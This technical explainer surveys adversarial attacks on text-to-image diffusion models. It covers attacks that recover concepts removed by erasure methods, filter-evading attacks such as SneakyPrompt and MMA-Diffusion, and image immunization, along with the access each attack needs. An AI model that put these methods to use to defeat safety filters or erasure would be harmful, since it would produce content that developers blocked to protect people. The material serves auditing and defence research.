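# White-box and black-box attacks on diffusion models, and the auxiliary models that guide them

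## How text-to-image diffusion models work and where they can be attacked

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation, a small change to a prompt or an image that makes the model produce something its user or developer did not intend. The difficulty of the search depends on how much of the model the attacker can inspect and on the signal the attacker uses to compare changes. That signal may come from the attacked model or from an auxiliary model, such as a second diffusion model or an image classifier.

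Most published attacks target Stable Diffusion, a family of open-source models that is very widely used, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). So it makes sense to use Stable Diffusion to explain how text-to-image diffusion models are built.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Earlier diffusion models removed noise directly from the pixels, and training the strongest of them could take hundreds of GPU days. Rombach and colleagues instead ran the whole process on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of 8 (one of the settings they tried), a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes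 a 64 × 64 grid.

Software first splits a prompt, such as "a church on a hill at dusk", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding. The text encoder then processes these vectors together, so that the vector for "dusk" also carries information about the church and the hill. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

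The next component, the denoiser, is the network that does most of the computation. Generation begins with a latent grid of random numbers. At each step, the denoiser takes the current grid, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise in the grid. A procedure called the sampler subtracts some of the predicted noise, and the result becomes the input to the next step. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which compute a weight for each prompt token at every position in the grid and mix in the token vectors according to those weights. The word "church" can therefore have a strong effect on the middle of the picture and almost none on the sky.

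In practice the denoiser runs twice per step, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ stands for the text vectors, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction and $w$ is the guidance scale, a number above 1. A larger $w$ makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The original sampling method needed around 1,000 steps. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes later samplers that skip many of these steps, which makes them faster but lowers image quality somewhat. After the last step, an image decoder expands the clean latent into pixels.

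The image encoder, the decoder's counterpart, compresses a picture into a latent. Generating an image from text alone doesn't require the encoder, because the latent starts as noise, but editing an existing image does. When a user uploads a photograph of a white cow on a beach and asks for a black cow, the encoder compresses the photograph, the sampler adds noise to the resulting latent, and the denoiser removes the noise, guided by the new prompt. The encoder is also used in fine-tuning, where a user trains an existing model a little further on a handful of pictures so that it can reproduce a particular dog or a painter's style.

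Newer models have replaced some of these parts. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer instead of the 2021 design's U-Net, an older type of image network. The description above fits Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the versions researchers have attacked most, but a commercial service may well run something different today.

### The denoising error

A single quantity drives the training of the denoiser, and many attacks use it again for their own purposes. For a latent diffusion model with text, Rombach and colleagues write it as

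$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $z_0$ is the latent of a training picture, fresh from the image encoder, and $y$ is its caption.
- $\tau(y)$ is the output of the text encoder for that caption (the $c$ of the guidance formula).
- $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution, one number for each number in the latent.
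- $t$ is a step, picked at random. The larger $t$ is, the more noise goes in.
- $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, with weights $\theta$.
- The double bars with the small 2s mean: take the difference for each number, square it, add up the squares. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, noise and steps.

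For example, suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.4, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.05. The denoiser takes the whole noisy latent as input. If it predicts −0.1 for the noise at this position, the squared error there is (−0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.09.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel arrived at this simple form, for pixels and without text, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They dropped the different weights that the underlying probability theory gives each step, so training puts less emphasis on steps with very little noise and more on the difficult ones.

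Training keeps the pictures and captions fixed and changes the weights until the error is small. An attacker who has the model can instead keep the weights fixed and change the prompt or the picture. The error is a useful signal for this because it is usually lower when the prompt fits the picture.

### What an attacker can change, and what stands in the way

An attacker can perturb the prompt, the picture that a user uploads for editing, or the pictures that somebody will later use for fine-tuning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues sort prompt changes into changes to characters (such as a typo), words and whole sentences. They cite an experiment in which just five random characters at the end of a prompt substantially altered the picture.

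Developers can protect a model with a prompt filter, which rejects a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter, or safety checker, which examines the finished picture. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the common controls that don't change the model's weights. Once the weights are public, users can therefore run the model without these filters. The first Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who ran the code at home could disable it. The developers then trained version 2.0 on a data set without explicit pictures, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

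Gandikota and colleagues proposed something cheaper, which has since become a field of its own. Concept erasure (also "unlearning") means altering a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$, and trains a second copy to match this target whenever the concept $c$ is in the prompt:

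$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

The bracketed term is the difference that guidance adds in ordinary generation, but here it is scaled by a strength $\eta$ and subtracted. If the frozen denoiser predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", then with $\eta = 1$ the edited model learns to predict −0.1 for "Van Gogh", a step away from the style instead of towards it. Training takes 1,000 updates.

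The effect of erasing a concept depends on which weights the developer edits. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, the model lost Van Gogh's style where the prompt named him and kept other painters' styles nearly intact. When they changed the other layers, traces of his style also vanished from pictures in other styles. They recommend that second edit for content that a model might produce even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Other methods fine-tune the text encoder instead of the denoiser, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats these as a separate branch.

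Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the model's weights. The success rates below show that this claim has not held up. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) give the likely reason in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Erasure adjusts weights or embeddings near the concept but does not undo what the model learned from its training data. They write that no existing method guarantees that the model can no longer generate the concept.

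### Who attacks, and why

Some attackers want pictures that a developer has tried to prevent. Auditors try to produce the same pictures to find out whether a protection holds before someone with worse intentions does. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tests models that had supposedly lost a painting style or an object by searching for prompts that bring it back.

Image owners can also use the same mathematics as other attackers, but to protect their images. A person who posts a portrait online may first add a perturbation too faint to notice, in the hope that an editing model will fail to edit the picture convincingly. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) calls this immunizing the image, and uses "adversary" for the person who wants to edit it. A painter may perturb her work in the same way before publishing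 it, so that a model fine-tuned on it fails to capture her style.

These groups also differ in their access to the model. An auditor at the company that built it has its weights (white-box access), while a member of the public may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box access). Image owners are often worst off because they cannot know which editor a stranger will use. *MIRAGE* (2026) addresses closed commercial editors, for which its review of earlier work found no immunization method.

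### Following a gradient across pixels

Every attacker needs a number to minimize, called the loss. For the owner of a photograph, the loss might be the distance between the model's output and a plain grey picture. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. A 512 × 512 pixel colour picture contains 786,432 numbers. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute all 786,432 slopes in one backward pass through the network (backpropagation). Without the weights, the attacker would have to change the values slightly and run the model again each time to measure the effect on the loss.

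The standard way to use these slopes is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a central place in research on image classifiers, where the attacker pushes the loss up. For an attacker who wants the loss to fall, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_r\big(\delta - s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

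where $\delta$ is the perturbation so far, $\nabla_\delta L$ the gradient, $s$ the step size and $r$ the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. The projection $\Pi_r$ takes every change that has gone past the limit and sets it back to the limit.

Here is one step of the attack for three pixel values on the usual 0 to 255 scale, with a step size of 3 and a limit of 8. Earlier steps have already changed each value.

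| Original value | Change so far | Slope of the loss | Change after the step | Change after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +7 | −0.80 | +10 | +8 | 128 |
| 64 | −2 | +0.30 | −5 | −5 | 59 |
| 200 | −8 | +0.05 | −11 | −8 | 192 |

In the top row, the slope is negative, so raising the value lowers the loss. The step carries the change to +10, and the projection brings it back to +8. In the bottom row, the value was already at its limit and stays there. The formula keeps only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 0.05 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 0.80. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new picture and repeats the process.

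Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points for each of several small pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method based on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. That evidence concerns small image classifiers, though, and a diffusion model applies its denoiser many times in a row. If the loss depends on the finished picture, every iteration of the attack needs a backward pass through all those applications. The attack may also need many iterations. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack on a classifier may need thousands before one can trust its estimate of robustness.

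### Why prompts are harder

Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change them in small steps, the way a pixel value can be raised from 120 to 121. The vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder holds about 49,000 tokens, so even three free positions in a prompt allow more than 100 trillion combinations, far too many to try.

Embeddings partly solve this problem because they are vectors of real numbers and have gradients. An attacker can move an embedding in the direction that lowers the loss, just as with pixels. But the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token, so the attacker has to map it back to one.

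A toy example with two-number embeddings shows how mapping an embedding back to the nearest token can fail. Suppose "barn" sits at (0.40, 0.10) and "chapel" at (0.90, 0.50), and the search starts from "barn". A few steps take it to (0.55, 0.25). The nearest token is still "barn", at a distance of 0.21 against 0.43 for "chapel", so mapping back returns the search to its starting point. If the search continues to (0.70, 0.35), the nearest token becomes "chapel". But the attacker found a low loss at (0.70, 0.35), and the loss at "chapel" could be higher than it was at the start.

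Zhang, Jia and colleagues deal with this by converting the embeddings back to real tokens as part of the method. They add extra tokens before the original prompt (three for styles and objects, five for the longer prompts in their other tests) and adjust the embeddings for 40 iterations. They use a version of projected gradient descent in which the projection maps embeddings back to text, whereas the projection in the pixel version keeps changes within a set limit. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can also skip the text and feed in the optimized embeddings directly, but this is not possible on a service that accepts only typed prompts.

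### Attack success rate

Nearly every experiment in this field reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended result. For an erased concept $c$, Mansi and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A(c)|}\sum_{p \in A(c)} D\big(f_{\theta'}(p)\big)$$

where $A(c)$ is a finite set of adversarial prompts, $f_{\theta'}(p)$ is the picture that the edited model generates from prompt $p$, and $D$ is a detector that returns 1 if the concept is in the picture and 0 if it is not. Fifty prompts and sixteen detections make 32%.

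Some of those successes may not be due to the attack. Erasure is often incomplete, so the plain prompt "wheatfield with crows by Vincent van Gogh" may still produce the style. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the success rate into the share that succeeds with the original prompt and the share that the perturbation adds. (They write at one point that a high rate before the attack signals robustness, which must be a slip, since it signals the opposite.) They used 50 prompts for each concept and kept each test case's random seed and guidance scale fixed, so that a success caused by a new seed would not be credited to the attack. The table gives some of their results for ESD and two other erasure methods, Forget-Me-Not and unified concept editing. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the attack's success rate among prompts that failed without it.

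| Erased concept | Erasure method | Success with no attack | Success with attack | Failures turned into successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% | 32% | 31% |
| Van Gogh's style | Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 56% | 51% |
| Van Gogh's style | Unified concept editing | 62% | 94% | 84% |
| Church | ESD | 14% | 60% | 53% |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 96% | 92% |

Against unified concept editing, 94% of the prompts worked with the attack, but 62% worked without it. The attack added 32 percentage points there, about the same as the 30 it added against ESD. However, it converted most of the 38% of prompts that had failed against unified concept editing, and fewer than a third of the 98% that had failed against ESD.

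The measured success rate depends on the detector as well as the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among 129 painting styles, and an image counts as a success in the table only if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first. If a top-three ranking counts, the success rate against ESD rises from 32% to 76% with the attack and from 2% to 16% without it.

The success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker makes, where a query is one input and the output it returns. Mansi and colleagues ran three prompt-search methods with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries against three models that were supposedly no longer able to generate sexual content. At 100 queries, the success rate was zero for all three models. At 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for unified concept editing and 60% for TraSCE, a method that requires no retraining. Results varied more between repeated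 runs as the budget grew, and ESD's highest rate in any run was 20%. None of the success rates had levelled off by 10,000 queries.

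## White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Researchers usually sum up an attacker's view of a model in one of three labels. Truong and colleagues define them for diffusion models as follows:

- White-box: the attacker has the weights, the architecture, the source code and any other internal details. Anyone who downloads an open model is in this position.
- Grey-box: the attacker can extract the denoiser's output at each step of generation but does not have the weights.
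- Black-box: the attacker sees only the finished pictures.

Wei and colleagues repeat these definitions almost word for word. The white-box and black-box definitions are common across the field, but researchers define grey-box differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024), another survey, applies it to any partial knowledge, such as the architecture or a pre-trained encoder. *I See Dead People* (2023) uses the word in that sense for an attack on image-captioning models, where the attacker has the image encoder but knows nothing about the rest of the model.

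Truong and colleagues' definitions don't cover an attacker who has only a diffusion model's text encoder. This attacker has access to more than the finished images but less than the full model, and doesn't see the denoiser's output. A broader definition of grey-box access, in which the attacker has some but not all of the model's components or intermediate outputs, covers this case.

The broader definition is also vaguer. It covers access to a text encoder, which helps an attacker perturb prompts, and access to an image encoder, which helps perturb photographs, though neither is useful for the other task. A list of what the attacker has is more informative than a label. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey mainly of attacks that use diffusion models as a tool, partly does this by recording the attacker's knowledge, the query budget and the accessibility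 of the target separately.

### What the attacker has

The table below lists seven things an attacker may have, with an example for each. Three of the examples were mentioned above. UnlearnDiffAtk is the attack on erased models in *To Generate or Not?*, and PhotoGuard is Salman and colleagues' method for immunizing photographs. QF-Attack is the five-character attack introduced in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023). It pushes a prompt's text vectors away from their original values. DiffZOO (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) swaps words in a prompt and scores the resulting pictures. SneakyPrompt also swaps words, using reinforcement learning to choose them.

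| What the attacker has | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser weights | The denoising error and its gradient | UnlearnDiffAtk |
| Text encoder | The exact text vectors for any prompt, and their gradients | QF-Attack |
| Image encoder | The exact latent for any picture, and its gradient | PhotoGuard (encoder version) |
| Intermediate outputs | The noise predicted at each step, without gradients | Membership inference |
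| Final images | Something to score after each query | DiffZOO |
| Notice of refusal | A yes or no after each query | SneakyPrompt |
| Control of the random seed | A fair comparison between two prompts | QF-Attack (in its evaluation, not its search) |

An attack often needs several of these at once. UnlearnDiffAtk has to carry the gradient from the denoising error back to the prompt, so it needs the text encoder as well as the denoiser. PhotoGuard exists in two versions with different needs. In Truong and colleagues' notation, with $c$ for the photograph and $c_{tgt}$ for the target image, they are

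$$\min_\delta \lVert \mathcal{E}(c+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(c_{tgt}) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\delta \lVert \mathcal{G}(c+\delta) - c_{tgt} \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the image encoder and $\mathcal{G}$ is the whole editing process, from uploaded photograph to finished picture. The version on the left needs only the encoder, while the one on the right needs every component because its gradient passes through all of them. Truong and colleagues list both under a single white-box entry, which obscures that someone with access only to the encoder could still use the version on the left.

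An example of an attack that uses intermediate outputs comes from the neighbouring field of membership inference, where the attacker wants to know whether a particular picture was in the model's training data. Models tend to respond differently to pictures they have seen in training, so the attacker computes an error from the denoiser's intermediate outputs for that picture and compares it with a threshold. Truong and colleagues mark several such attacks as grey-box, but their table of adversarial attacks has only white-box and black-box columns.

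A service that showed users unfinished pictures would reveal something similar, though the early pictures would be of little use. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), whose *GuardPaint* defence inspects pictures during generation, report that coherent structure typically appears only after 70–80% of the denoising process.

An attacker learns less from a refusal than from an image. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, treats the model and its prompt and output filters as a single system. Its formula gives the same result whichever filter blocks the request, so an attacker who sees only "refused" cannot tell whether the prompt or the image caused it.

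A label such as "white-box" also has to specify which part of the system it applies to, because someone might have the model's weights but know nothing about the filters around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore have a separate category for safeguards that outsiders cannot examine, such as those inside the commercial models Midjourney and DALL·E 3.

Finally, the random seed determines the noise from which generation starts. Suppose a classifier gives the pictures from two prompts "church" scores of 0.42 and 0.47. If the same prompt can score anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the seed, the difference may be chance. An attacker who can fix the seed knows that the difference comes from the prompts. Zhuang and colleagues used the same seeds for pictures with and without their perturbation, and averaged their scores over ten pictures per prompt. On a service that picks a new seed every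 time, an attacker would need extra queries to average out the variation between seeds.

### Where the labels conflict

Most published attacks still have a single label, and authors often label the same attack differently. The table compares the labels in two surveys (Truong; Zhang and Hu) with those in three papers that classify earlier attacks. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell both use CLIP to search for prompts, and RIATIG uses a genetic algorithm. A dash means that the source does not classify that attack.

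| Attack | Truong and colleagues | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Dhoot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | White | White | White | – | – |
| SneakyPrompt | Black | Black | Black | Black | Black |
| QF-Attack | White | White | Black, but not strictly | – | – |
| MMA-Diffusion | White | White | White | White | Black |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | White | Black, but not strictly | "Model-agnostic" | Black |
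| RIATIG | White in the table, black in the text | Black | – | – | – |

No one disputes that UnlearnDiffAtk is white-box, since it needs gradients through the denoiser, or that SneakyPrompt is black-box, since it learns from the victim model's responses. The other four are harder to classify.

Zhuang and colleagues, who introduced QF-Attack, define white-box attacks as those with full access to the victim and black-box attacks as those with access only to its input and output. QF-Attack fits neither definition, because it assumes an attacker who has CLIP's text encoder but is "blind to the diffusion model". They call the attack "query-free" instead, because the search never runs the diffusion model. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) classifies it as black-box but acknowledges in the same sentence that the encoder is part of the model. QF-Attack is a grey-box attack under the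 broader definition above.

Truong and colleagues aren't consistent about text encoders either. They list the encoder as the source of guidance for both QF-Attack and CharGrad, but call the first white-box and the second black-box. CharGrad replaces single characters with similar-looking ones ("br0wn" for "brown") and estimates a gradient by testing a sample of replacements, which is perhaps why they call it black-box. But then the label would describe the search method, not the attacker's access, and QF-Attack would need both labels. Zhuang and colleagues gave the attacker the same encoder each time, but ran QF-Attack with gradient descent and also with greedy and genetic searches, which don't need gradients.

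The table's entry for RIATIG looks like a plain error. Truong and colleagues say in their text that RIATIG evolves prompts by mutation without any access to the model's parameters, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues also call it black-box. But the two surveys disagree about what RIATIG compares. Truong and colleagues say it compares the generated picture with a target image, which requires only the victim model's output. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say it compares the prompt's CLIP text vector with the target's CLIP image vector. If Zhang, Hu and colleagues are right, RIATIG also relies on a text encoder and raises the same question as QF-Attack.

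Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) use the grey-box label in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*. Their attack adds words to a prompt so that the model draws an object the original prompt never mentions. They assume that the attacker has the text encoder but treats the denoiser and the image decoder as black boxes. Truong and colleagues list an attack that matches this description, under the name TargetedAdv, as white-box. Zhang and Wang also co-wrote the Zhang and Hu survey, which came out later in 2024. It has no grey-box category, and lists an attack with the same objective among those that use a white-box algorithm.

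The conflict over MMA-Diffusion has a different cause. Four of the five groups call it white-box. Dhoot and colleagues include it among attacks whose user has "only query access" and no knowledge of parameters or gradients, even though JailbreakDiffBench, whose protocol they follow, calls it white-box. They also describe it as using CLIP "offline", meaning before anyone queries the victim model. Either label is defensible, depending on which stage of the attack it refers to. Computing the prompts requires gradients through CLIP, but submitting the finished prompts to another model requires only query access.

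The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe an attack on a particular model, so the same list of prompts can be black-box for one model and grey-box for another. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models that Dhoot and colleagues test, "no knowledge of parameters" is probably too strong, because its text encoder comes from CLIP.

### Whether a public encoder counts as access

In *DiffZOO*, Dang and colleagues argue for a strict definition of black-box access. They say an attack that uses CLIP's text encoder is not strictly black-box, because the encoder is one of the victim's own components. If the victim uses a different text encoder, they add, the attack becomes a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the prompt on one network and hopes it works on another. In their own setting, the attacker can only send prompts to an interface and see the images it returns.

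Researchers usually justify assuming that an attacker has access to CLIP by noting that anyone can download it. Zhang, Wang and Liu argue that diffusion models generally use a frozen copy of CLIP's text encoder, so an attacker can easily get one. A security test without this access would understate what real attackers can do.

The reply shows that the attack is realistic, but not that it is black-box. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the picture only through the text vectors, so two prompts with the same text vectors produce the same picture from the same seed, whatever the denoiser's weights are. An attacker with the encoder can find such pairs without querying the victim, while someone who can only send prompts and look at pictures would have to find them by trial and error. The attacker with the encoder therefore knows more about the victim, even though that knowledge is freely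 available.

The reply also holds only if the attacker knows which encoder the victim uses and the developer hasn't changed it. Some concept erasure methods fine-tune the text encoder, so the public CLIP no longer exactly matches the victim's encoder. An attacker who relies on the public CLIP will then compute slightly wrong vectors and may not notice.

### The victim, the surrogate and the guide

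Much of this confusion comes from treating three things as one: the attacker's access to the victim, a surrogate that stands in for something the attacker can't access, and an auxiliary guidance model (a guide) that steers the search toward better changes.

An attacker who has the victim's complete weights does not need a surrogate, because they can work on the original model. They may still need a guide. A diffusion model's weights do not include a rule for deciding whether a picture shows a church, so an attacker who wants pictures of churches may need a classifier that recognizes them.

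Research on attacks against multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, has begun to separate these roles. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the victim, a commercial model that returns only text, from a set of surrogates with open weights, which supply all the gradients. A third "probing" model answers questions about the picture. The attacker uses its answers to estimate which changes in meaning are most likely to work, but never computes gradients through it. The victim can also serve as the probing model, and the paper counts the queries sent to it during the search separately from the final query that tests the result.

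The next table applies the same distinctions to diffusion models. AdvDM protects paintings against fine-tuning, and P4D attacks erased models.

| Attack and victim | Access to the victim during the search | Surrogate | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk on an erased model | All weights | None | None |
| P4D on an erased model | All weights | None | Stable Diffusion before the erasure |
| DiffZOO on a hosted model | Queries | None | Image classifier |
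| TargetedAdv on Stable Diffusion | Text encoder and some generated pictures | None | CLIP's image encoder |
| QF-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder | None | None |
| QF-Attack on a model with a different text encoder | None | CLIP's text encoder | None |
| AdvDM against an unknown model | None | A diffusion model on the painter's computer | None |
| SneakyPrompt on a hosted model | Queries | A text encoder | CLIP's image encoder |

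UnlearnDiffAtk has access to the erased model and uses no auxiliary model. It is guided by the erased model's own denoising error on a target image. In the AdvDM row, the painter has only a surrogate, a diffusion model on her own computer that stands in for the victim. She uses the surrogate's denoising error to judge which changes to the painting are better.

In DACA, as Dhoot and colleagues describe it, a language model guides the attack by rewriting the prompt. The language model doesn't stand in for any part of the image model under attack, and the rewriting itself doesn't require access to that model.

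P4D and AdvDM both involve a diffusion model on the attacker's computer, but they use it differently. P4D's attacker has the victim, the model under attack, which is a version of Stable Diffusion that has lost the ability to draw, say, churches. The original Stable Diffusion can still draw them. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, P4D looks for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original does for the word "church" (the church example is not theirs). The painter who uses AdvDM has no access to the victim, so she uses her own diffusion model as a substitute.

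DiffZOO shows that a strict black-box attack may still depend heavily on other models. Dang and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the victim model, but their method needs a classifier to score each picture and a language model such as BERT to supply synonyms. The attack still counts as black-box because both models are separate from the victim. However, an attacker without a suitable classifier could not run the search.

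Truong and colleagues' table of 17 adversarial attacks (14 white-box, three black-box) has a column for "auxiliary guidance", which they define as the additional machine learning models that a method needs to guide its search. Only some entries fit this definition, such as the style-transfer model behind Glaze, another tool for protecting paintings. The image encoder listed for PhotoGuard and the text encoder listed for QF-Attack are parts of the attacked model, and the entry for AdvDM is just "diffusion model". The entry for UnlearnDiffAtk is "target image", although they note that this attack needs no additional classifier or diffusion model. SneakyPrompt's entry, reinforcement learning, is a search method. The column is a useful record of where each attack gets its signal, but not a reliable count of extra models.

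For TargetedAdv, the column names an image classifier. Zhang, Wang and Liu define success by the label a classifier gives the generated picture, but their search doesn't optimize that label directly. They first have Stable Diffusion generate reference pictures of the wanted object, then adjust the prompt until its text vector resembles the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for those pictures. An attacker would need the image encoder to guide the search and the classifier to check the result, so a paper that reports only one of them describes the required access incompletely.

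### How a model's release decides the level

If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can have every component on the list, including the seed. In 2026, Dhoot and colleagues attached their defence to five models, all with published weights: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. The defence has to read and replace latents during generation, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

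Researchers often test black-box attacks on open models because it is convenient, so the label on a result describes the access the attack used, which may be less than the model offers. Without the new defence, MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded 5.25% of the time on SDXL and 4.25% on FLUX.1-dev, according to figures that Dhoot and colleagues took from the benchmark. Those prompts were computed with CLIP, so the rates don't measure what an attacker could achieve with gradients through SDXL or FLUX.1-dev, which anyone with a copy of the model can compute.

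A closed model can still give partial access if its developer built it around a public text encoder. An attacker who knows or correctly guesses which encoder it uses can compute the exact text vectors for any prompt. If the model also uses a private encoder, the attacker knows only some of the vectors that reach the denoiser. Prompt rewriting reduces the attacker's advantage further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe defences, such as POSI, in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. The image model then encodes the rewritten prompt, while the attacker has vectors only for the original.

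An attacker targeting a hosted model with private components sees only its images and refusals, and may be able to choose the seed. In their 2024 survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found three automatic attacks aimed at DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, all of which used a language model to write the prompts. They also describe an indirect attack, which computes prompts on an open copy of Stable Diffusion and then tries them on the closed model. The attacker has white-box access to the open model but only black-box access to the closed one, so a paper that gives the attack a single label should specify which model the label refers to.

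The same ambiguity affects every image-protection method in Truong and colleagues' table. They label all eight attacks that perturb pictures as white-box, which is accurate when a researcher chooses the model to test. A painter using the same method can't choose which model will be used on the pictures, so the method becomes a transfer attack on an unknown model.

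## Guidance from a diffusion model's denoising error

Suppose a model has been modified to erase a concept, such as churches. An auditor who has the model's weights can use the denoising error to search for prompts that still bring the concept back. Measuring the error for a given prompt on a noisy picture of a church takes one run of the denoiser, and the error's gradient indicates how to change the prompt. This is faster than trying prompts one at a time and looking at the pictures.

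Two attacks from autumn 2023 use this signal. P4D, which Chin, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), compares the erased model's prediction with that of the original, unerased model. UnlearnDiffAtk compares the erased model's prediction with the noise itself, so it doesn't need the original model.

### The two objectives

P4D works in three steps:

1. The intact model generates a target image from an ordinary prompt $c$, such as "a church on a hill".
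2. The image encoder compresses the target image into a latent, and the attacker adds the noise for a randomly chosen step $t$ to get $z_t$.
3. Both denoisers receive $z_t$. The intact one also receives $c$, and the erased one receives a candidate prompt $c'$. The attacker changes $c'$ to bring the two predictions closer together.

If two denoisers start from the same noisy latent and keep predicting the same noise, they should end up with similar pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk also starts from a noisy target image, but it adjusts $c'$ until the erased denoiser predicts the noise that the attacker added. With $\theta$ for the intact model's weights and $\theta'$ for the erased model's, the objectives are

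$$\text{P4D:}\quad \min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c') \rVert_2^2\big]$$

$$\text{UnlearnDiffAtk:}\quad \min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c') \rVert_2^2\big]$$

Suppose the added noise at one position is −0.4. The intact model predicts −0.3 there, and the erased model, given the candidate prompt, predicts 0.1. P4D compares the two models' predictions, so its squared difference is (−0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.16. UnlearnDiffAtk compares the added noise with the erased model's prediction, so its squared difference is (−0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.25. Both attacks would search for a prompt that lowers the erased model's prediction.

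The attacks need the following networks:

| Stage | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The whole intact model, to generate the target image, and the image encoder | The image encoder |
| At each iteration | Text encoder and erased denoiser, with gradients; intact denoiser, without | Text encoder and erased denoiser, with gradients |

Running the intact denoiser less than doubles the computation, because its prompt never changes and no gradient has to pass through it. Zhang and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk took about a quarter less time per prompt.

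P4D's intact model must also use the same latent format and noise schedule as the erased one, or the two models' predictions aren't comparable. For models erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the intact version is free to download. But if a company released only the erased version of a private model, outsiders could use UnlearnDiffAtk on it but not P4D.

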